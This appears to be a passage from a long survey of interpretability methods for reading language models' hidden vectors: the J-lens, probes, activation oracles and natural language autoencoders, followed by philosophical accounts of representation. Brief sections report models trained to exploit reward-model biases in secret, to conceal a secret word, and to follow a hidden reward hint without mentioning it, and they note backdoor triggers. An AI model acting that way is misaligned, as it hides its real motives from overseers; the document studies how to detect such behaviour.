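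The Qwen team also found words that describe a task rather than a topic. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens. At the end of ambiguous English sentences, the J-lens often gave tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these tokens appeared first, and "song" or "poem" followed soon after. They were much less common when the text made its genre clear.

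To test whether these tokens mattered, the team steered the hidden vectors away from the tokens' directions. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun, but after steering it tended to praise the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls the result preliminary because the team picked the prompts by hand, steering at a single position had no effect, and steering can simply damage a model. If the result holds up, some of the words in a vector name an operation the model is about to carry out, in a language it won't use in its output.

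### GPT-2 and the pull of common words

In an independent test, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. That result alone is not very surprising, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at this in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also did worse on the tokens one to five positions further ahead, where it should have an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it typically gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. Computing the lens from 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped, and leaving out the first 32 positions of each text helped a lot but did not close the gap.

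The test didn't check for unspoken intermediate words, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens could find any in GPT-2. A model that small may not have many. The Anthropic researchers studied large models and say they don't know how their findings change with model size.

The same experiment illustrates a more general worry that common words rank high in a readout whatever the vector contains. GPT-2's final normalisation ends with a learned shift, which gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty in every text. This adjustment correlates at about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing the shift pushed the correct tokens far down the ranking under both lenses. In the lowest layer, their typical rank fell from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens, and the logit lens stayed ahead at every layer. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1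 percent of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by giving the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces, for all 60 prompts.

Models without such a shift don't have this constant, but tokens with long unembedding rows can have a similar advantage. Nanda suspects this may explain part of the preference for English words in middle layers. Frequency is a good reason to distrust a list of top tokens on its own, but it can't explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" changes 8 to 6, because the replacement doesn't change how common any word is.

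### Words by construction

The J-lens finds directions by their effect on output tokens, so finding directions that make the model say words shouldn't count as a discovery. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will also use those directions to work out something else. A lens computed from general text has no information about how many legs an ant has, yet the swap still produced the right number. The split test supports the same conclusion, since it began with a representation made by averaging hidden vectors, without using the lens.

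A vector can make a model likely to say a word later without making it say the word immediately. In one experiment, researchers told the model that they might have planted a concept in its hidden vectors and asked which one. While the model read the question, they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to those hidden vectors. The model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its answer where it had to name the concept. The researchers tested 100 words this way, and the model named the planted word in most cases.

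The J-lens can only output tokens, so it can't be used to detect whether a model's working content also takes other forms. Nanda expects many concepts to have directions that match no token, and thinks of the J-lens as an approximation to whatever the model uses. This raises the question of why output words come close at all. He suggests one possible explanation, which is that the parts of a model that write a concept and the parts that read it have to use the same direction, but any direction would work. In this explanation, training on different texts pushes the shared direction many ways. Most of these pushes cancel out, but the push towards saying the concept's name recurs across texts, so the shared direction drifts that way.

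J-lens directions are more effective for interventions than logit-lens directions, but the difference is one of degree. Earlier researchers had redirected two-step answers with logit-lens directions, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, overstates the logit lens's weakness when it describes the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for interventions. In Anthropic's comparison, erasing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as erasing either alternative, and swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often.

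The lens also needs adjusting when the architecture changes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that word-like content appears in looped transformers too, which run the same layers several times. Where researchers can read that content and where they can change it depend on the model. In Mamba models, Wang and Reid found more of the intermediate words when they read the running state together with the residual stream than when they read the residual stream alone.

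Even a perfect list of words would leave out how they fit together. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the J-lens directions also encode which concept fills which role. Interventions gave no evidence that the models used these directions to assign roles, although pushing along them slightly shifted what two of the three models said about the roles. Control interventions had the expected effects, so a weak method is unlikely to explain the lack of evidence. If a model keeps track of who bit whom, it must do so at least partly in some other form.

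## Content that no single token names

The J-lens can output only tokens, so its word lists don't show how much else a hidden vector contains. Premise 3 requires a readout to recover most of what the vector holds and most of what later layers use. A readout can recover very different amounts of each, as the J-lens does.

### How much of the vector the words account for

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures the first amount by rebuilding Sonnet 4.5's hidden vectors as positively weighted sums of J-lens vectors. The Anthropic researchers kept adding J-lens vectors until one more improved the match less than a random direction would. They typically stopped at about 25 vectors in the middle layers and almost immediately in the first third of the network. The J-lens vectors never explained over 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same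 number of random directions did.

Twenty-five active vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas, because the model seems to represent a category through its members. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens also gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at any comma included only about six of the words read so far, even counting all the middle layers together. In 80-word lists drawn from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet.

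Variance measures how far the vectors spread around their average, not how later layers use them. Suppose a vector has two independent numbers. The first is 10 or −10 and the second is 1 or −1, with both values equally likely in each case. The first number contributes 100 of the total variance of 101. If later layers use only the second, 99 percent of the variance has no effect on the output.

The real case is similar but less extreme. The researchers split averaged representations of many concepts into a J-lens part and a remainder, as they did for the two-step questions. The J-lens part typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and tried to replace that item with another using each part separately, scaled to the same size. The J-lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of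 trials, while the remainder did so in only 5 percent.

One likely reason is that later layers amplify the J-lens directions. In the middle of the network, the next feed-forward block responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random direction of the same length. This measurement is rough because the researchers fed the block each direction alone, while in ordinary use the block's response also depends on the rest of the vector.

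At every position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, excluding those for any word the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on translation, sonnet writing and simple code-breaking fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before, and most of its next-token predictions in ordinary text changed much less than its answers to the two-step questions. The rest of the hidden vector is therefore enough for much of what a language model does, even without the unspoken words. Because the researchers kept the directions for words about to be output, the experiment doesn't test whether the model could also do without early versions of the next token.

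### A division that starts from the predicted token

Guda divides the vector differently, first removing the component along the predicted token's unembedding row. He then splits what is left into three parts: the few directions along which vectors differ most between prompts, the next few, and the remainder. The figures below are for ten instruction-tuned models on prompts with one-token answers.

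| Part of the vector | Effective dimensions | What happens when it is disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Along the predicted token's row | 1 | – |
| Directions that vary most between prompts | About 4 | The text changes at once, often to a different task |
| Directions that vary most after those | About 10.5 | The text changes some tokens later but keeps to the task |
| Remainder | 33–65 | Generation suffers at every step |

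"Effective dimensions" here means the participation ratio, which counts how many directions carry a comparable share of the variance. If the variances along the directions are $\lambda_i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Three directions with variances of 4, 4 and 4 give a participation ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. The remainder spans thousands of dimensions, but its participation ratio is much lower because it varies little along most of them.

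Guda calls the first three parts the prediction interface and finds that it doesn't widen in models with longer vectors. The numbers are small partly because the prompts covered only 14 questions, each worded 16 ways. On open-ended story openings, the count in the second row of the table rose from four dimensions to an average of 13.6. Guda likewise concludes that what the prompts require determines the interface's width.

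The name "prediction interface" also implies more than the method can establish. Its second and third parts are perpendicular to the predicted token's row by construction, and Guda selects them for their variance, so they are close to the prediction only in his ordering. The difference in timing is therefore between directions of higher and lower variance, and doesn't show that the model reserves a region for its next token. The last row of the table is more relevant to premise 3, because the models depend on the remainder even though it has little direct effect on token scores. According to Guda, the remainder's direction matters far more than its length.

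### Using information without naming it

Two experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show that a model can use information whether or not the matching word in the readout plays a part. In the first, the model read a short Spanish passage with no mention of its language. The Anthropic researchers then gave it various tasks and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of each question.

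| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

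Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on essentially every trial and left the last two tasks largely unaffected. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks. "Spanish" could therefore appear there while the model was continuing the passage, even though the model wasn't using it. The model probably relied instead on the passage's vectors, which a swap at the question doesn't alter.

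In the second experiment, the model read text broken into lines of roughly equal length. When it continued the text, it broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length. But no number appeared in the J-lens readout anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the model answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model never wrote one.

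The researchers then swapped the J-lens vectors for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. The answer "46" became "65", and "F" became "S", as in "sixty", but the line breaks did not move. The unchanged line breaks add little evidence beyond the empty readout, because swaps mostly fail where the original word is weak. The main finding is the contrast between the tasks, which held across eleven passages. The model can track line length in a form the lens doesn't detect, and it converts the length into a number word when a task requires one.

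### Three kinds of content that token readouts miss

The readout can miss syntax, much as it missed position in the line-length experiment. When the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked for that word, it answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They also found that sparse autoencoder directions outside the J-lens words mostly represented syntax and similar bookkeeping.

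Some of the largest numbers in a hidden vector carry almost no information about the text. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and others described massive activations, a handful of values that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They usually occur at the first token and in the same few coordinates, whatever the text. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the positions that have them. Setting these values to zero ruined the models' predictions, while fixing them at their averages did almost no harm. The model needs them, but because they are nearly the same in every text, they don't correspond to a word that a readout could find.

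The third kind is concepts whose names take several tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken intermediate step is "black hole". The J-lens showed only "black", ranked eighth, and "black" could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, since "hole black" would have the same sum.

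Their method, Concept Lens, has the model complete promising tokens from the readout into whole phrases. It then gets a vector for each phrase by asking the model to keep the phrase in mind while reading an unrelated sentence, and compares that vector with the original one. On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time when the method started from the J-lens, and 54.5 percent when it started from a related lens. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases. The model sees the original prompt when it proposes phrases, so a phrase could come from the text instead of the vector. Comparing the vectors separately guards against this. Swapping the phrase vectors also changed the models' answers in the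 expected direction.

Concept Lens also found differences that did not show in a model's answers. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both versions of a puzzle, one of which was contradictory. The readout for the contradictory version included "contradiction between the statements".

### Asking a model to describe a vector

Some researchers have tried to get whole sentences, rather than short phrases, out of a hidden vector by having a language model describe it. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, does this without training. As in Pal and colleagues' transplants, a researcher takes the vector at the last token of a text and inserts it into a new run of the model. The new run uses a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model continues from there. The method's weakness is that the output also depends on the prompt. Gong and colleagues report that a later study found that familiar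 word associations can override the information in the inserted vector.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden vector $x_i$ at the matching placeholder:

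$$x_i' = x_i + \lVert x_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The formula rescales the added vector to the length of the one already there, so that vectors from different layers have comparable influence.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions given to a chatbot, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the vectors came from. The last kind needs no human labels, because the answer is already in the text.

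Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, and in this case the compressed form is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden vector in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from, reads the description and produces a vector of its own. If $x$ is the original vector, $d$ the description and $R(d)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

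$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(d) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to good reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. They later penalise the verbalizer for straying far from the style of those summaries. Some early runs without the initial training on summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

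They score an autoencoder by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The three Claude autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

That is far more than the 10 percent that J-lens vectors explain, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. The J-lens figure comes from summing a few fixed directions, while the reconstructor is a large network that can infer a whole vector from partial information in a few hundred tokens of text. The autoencoder also rescales every vector to the same length beforehand, so its descriptions can't capture differences in length, even though Gemma-3-27B, for example, has rare vectors much longer than the rest. Still, the score suggests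 that a page of English can specify most of what varies in these vectors, which no single token could do.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

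### Where the description comes from

A fluent description might depend little on the vector. The describing model could recover the original text from the vector and answer from that text, or it could add facts from its own memory. In either case, the description would give no evidence of what the studied model had inferred.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests the first possibility with the kind of question often used to evaluate these methods, such as which currency a country uses. The paper compares Patchscopes and a trained describer, a forerunner of the activation oracle, with a model that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained describer and the text-only model both averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the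 vectors at all its positions. Answering from this imperfect reconstruction worked as well, on average, as using the trained describer. So these tests can't show whether a method reads anything from the vector beyond the input text.

To test the second possibility, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a model on their biographies. The describing models had not been trained on these facts, so only the vectors could supply them. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the describing model had learned the facts and the studied model hadn't. Faithful descriptions should now have contained none of the facts, but the methods gave the "right" answers 12 to 50 percent of the time. Chance may explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes is tried once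 per layer. The zero scores are the clearer evidence that the describing models failed to recover what the studied model had learned.

Activation oracles did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle had been trained only on vectors from the original Gemma, so it couldn't have gotten the secret from the text or from its training. It named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An oracle can therefore extract information from the vectors that isn't in the text, although in this test it usually failed to.

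Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training by using questions that are hard to answer from the surrounding text. The new oracles gave fewer vague answers and invented fewer details, but still invented them often. Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, the original oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time when given a single token's vector. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

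They also found that some of the oracles' poor scores were misleading. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, one oracle did no better than chance because it nearly always answered "No". But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic cases from non-sycophantic ones fairly well.

The most striking autoencoder result comes from a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit those biases in secret. An autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though the documents weren't in the autoencoder's own training text. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so it could have already known the name, with the vector only triggering recall. The secret-word test avoids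 this problem because the oracle started from the unaltered model.

### A description can identify a vector and still be false

A further objection to autoencoders would hold even if every word of the description depended on the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to identify the vector. Suppose the verbalizer, given a vector from a text about Korean history, says the text mentions a king it never names. The claim is false, but it still points the reconstructor to the right dynasty, so training may reward it.

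Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In the source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it contained the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

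Such errors are common. In descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a separate model given only these descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in theirs.

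These figures don't measure errors about the model's own processing. For instance, a correct statement that the model suspects a test would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention a test. Nobody can check such statements against the text, but the high error rate among statements that can be checked is a reason to distrust them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, which were right more often than names or quotations, and trusting claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also checked whether the two modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its parts or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy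 to show reliably whether an individual claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which reconstruction depends on wording that makes false claims.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of a vector from the system prompt, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own vector, it chose odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no particular answer, so the model must have responded to something about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the vector is causally connected to the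 choice, but say it could represent the instructions or a leaning towards some output as easily as a belief.

A different training signal may reduce the errors. Lek and colleagues note that the current one gives no reward for some true information. Suppose a vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The two remaining possibilities still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer on average, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information. In their version, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the vector along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies the original as (1, 0). Descriptions trained this way were about as useful, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.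 The new signal still rewards whatever helps to recover the vector, which can include false claims.

Simpler tools sometimes extract more. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an autoencoder independently developed by Chalnev identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same vectors better. Some content may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it, and a describer built from a copy of the model could be unable to state it too.

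## When a readable vector can be said to have a meaning

The methods described so far can turn a hidden vector into a list of words or a page of English. Whether those words give the vector's meaning depends on what it takes for a vector to have a meaning. Under Premise 4, a vector's meaning is the information it holds and what later layers use it for. But philosophers who study how brain states come to represent the world often require more.

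### Four conditions for encoding

When people write that a vector encodes something, they may have any of four conditions in mind. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with a text about the Eiffel Tower as the example.

| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Information | Knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about whether the text is about the tower |
| Readout | A simple procedure, such as a linear probe, recovers this fact from the vector |
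| Use | Later layers rely on the vector as a sign of the tower, so a suitable change to it produces the output for another landmark |
| Function | The vector has the function of recording this fact, so it is wrong if it records the Eiffel Tower when the text is about Blackpool Tower |

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on information in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Current authors often measure it as mutual information,

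$$I(V; X) = H(X) - H(X \mid V),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about a fact $X$ before one knows the vector $V$, and $H(X \mid V)$ is what remains afterwards. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires only that this value be above zero, but adds further conditions about use.

The readout condition is familiar from probing. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describes it as requiring information to be in a usable format, for example one that allows linear decoding. The use condition is part of Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In Shea's summary, internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and take part in internal processes that serve some task or function. The function condition goes back to Ruth Millikan's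 1984 work. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), theories like hers appeal to evolutionary selection or a history of successful use.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three of these ideas (information, use and the possibility of error) into tests for language models, with the residual stream as one application. Harding also points out that a single vector carries no information in isolation, which affects every condition. If a model produced (2, 1) for every text, an observer would learn nothing about the text from seeing (2, 1). A vector is informative only if the model could have produced others and there is some way to decode them. This fits the earlier result that one can change a model's coordinates without changing any prediction.

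### Every vector identifies its whole prompt

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People don't use the information about the ink to navigate, and Yetman denies that the map represents the ink.

A hidden vector carries a lot of information of the second kind. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer gives every prompt a different final vector at the last position, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

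The proof takes any two prompts and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because transformers are built from very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on an extremely thin set of them. Suppose a model has two weights and turns one prompt into $w_1 + 2w_2$ and another into $2w_1 + w_2$. The two numbers are equal only if $w_1 = w_2$, which is a line in the plane of possible weights, and a random point in the plane has no chance of landing exactly on it. For a real transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero for all weights. They then prove that randomly chosen weights still have no chance of being in the thin set after ordinary gradient descent.

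They also looked for exceptions in trained models. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. Vectors less than 0.000001 apart would have counted as a match, but the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and again found no matching vectors.

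An observer who has the vectors at every position of one layer can even recover the text. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the observer can try tokens until one reproduces it. With that token known, the same search finds the second, and so on. An efficient version of this search recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in about 28 seconds each. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

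If the vector identifies the prompt, then $H(X \mid V)$ is zero for any fact $X$ that the prompt determines. The final vector at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" then carries complete information about which token the model ranks first, how many vowels the prompt contains, and whether the second word starts with "E". The vector encodes all of these under the information condition, so the claim that it encodes the next token is true but trivial.

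Some of this information may lie in differences too small for any later layer to respond to. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also points out that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense. Their individual operations can map different inputs to the same output, and an artificial input constructed to produce nearly the same output as the original text need not resemble that text.

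Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. By the same reasoning, a probe's success can show that information about the prompt is in a form the probe can extract, but not that the vector contains this information, since it almost certainly does whether or not the probe succeeds.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even that conclusion requires care, because a probe can learn part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a part-of-speech probe that could learn to label "walk" a verb without using any information in the vector about the word's role in the sentence.

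Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the whole text accordingly and trains the probe again. "Walk" might now count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe that does well on these labels must be good at memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

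A probe that scores 97 percent on the real labels and 92 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about grammar. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small nonlinear networks of similar accuracy.

The control also has a weakness, because it assumes that hidden vectors can't encode random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper describes a probe that scored 74 percent on random labels, just 20 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Hidden vectors often identify the current word, and in a control task the word determines the label, so a probe may get the random label right partly by reading the vector.

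A control therefore has to match the shortcut a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a written chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they must detect something besides position.

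*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. This is right if encoding means only that the readout condition is met. But training a probe and its control doesn't involve the model's later layers, so high selectivity doesn't show whether those layers use the property.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interventions are better evidence because they involve the later layers, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that they need restrictions too. The paper examines a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible map that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with values from another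 input, maps the result back to a hidden vector and runs the remaining layers. If the output changes as the algorithm's output would, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map of this kind exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for trained transformers. Another is that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some vector. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the vector, finds the value the algorithm would have computed, and, if that value is edited, returns a vector that leads to the required answer.

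They tested this on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have Kristi give something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the test gave nearly perfect scores for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters throughout training, and even before it, when the model's weights were random. The model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

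Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their scores roughly followed the model's progress in training and approached perfection only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, though they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn a little of the task. The near-perfect nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used new names, which suggests that a map should have to work on cases unlike those it was trained on.

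The use condition must therefore also limit the readout. The swap of "spider" for "ant" meets that limit fairly well, because its two directions came from general text. A large network trained to translate between vectors and sentences is far less constrained.

### What counts as using a vector

Harding's test for use treats probes as stand-ins for whatever method the later layers use to decode a vector. To keep only plausible stand-ins, Harding provisionally suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should do as well. The researcher then changes the vector so that all these probes' predictions of the property become less certain, while predictions from probes for other properties stay nearly the same. If the model's output gets worse in a way that fits the property, the model was using the vector's information about that property.

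Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If erasing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50 percent each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent, the edit probably changed the tense.

In practice, nobody can train probes for every other property, and related properties may share directions. Harding therefore accepts that evidence of use comes in degrees. This standard seems right for the experiments in earlier sections, few of which checked more than a handful of other properties.

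According to Yetman, a state represents something if the state carries information that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables the system to behave reliably in relation to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and does not mention error in any of them.

### Whether a vector can be mistaken

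The function condition adds the possibility of error, which many philosophers consider essential to meaning. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information, which is always true because it is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history. A rock and a thermometer both convey information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of indicating temperature, so only it can give a wrong reading.

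If a vector means whatever token the model goes on to output, it can never be wrong about the next token, which is a problem for the claim that it has a meaning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The answer is false, but the vector would mean "Sydney" and the model outputs "Sydney", so the vector would still be right about the next token.

In 1987, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about causes, which he called the disjunction problem. If a brain state means whatever triggers it, and a fox in poor light sometimes triggers the state for "dog", then the state means "dog or fox in poor light", so applying it to the fox is not an error. The next-token version defines a state's meaning by its effects instead of its causes, but it also rules out error.

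A defender can reply that a vector's function is to match the token that really comes next in the text. Training compares the model's prediction with that token, so the standard isn't arbitrary, and it does allow for error. It still differs from a standard based on facts about Australia:

| What the vector has to match | Text continues with "Canberra" | Text continues with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
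| The token the model outputs | Right | Right |
| The token in the text | Wrong | Right |
| The capital of Australia | Wrong | Wrong |

The right-hand column could describe a quiz transcript in which a contestant answers incorrectly. A model that predicts "Sydney" there has made the prediction that training rewards.

If the vector encodes a distribution, "right" and "wrong" are too crude even for the middle row. The toy model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.72 and "Rome" 0.27. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real next token, which is about 0.33 if the text continues with "Paris" and 1.33 if it continues with "Rome". Even an ideal predictor would sometimes get the higher error, because some texts can continue in more than one way. Only a forecast's performance over many texts can therefore show that it was poor.

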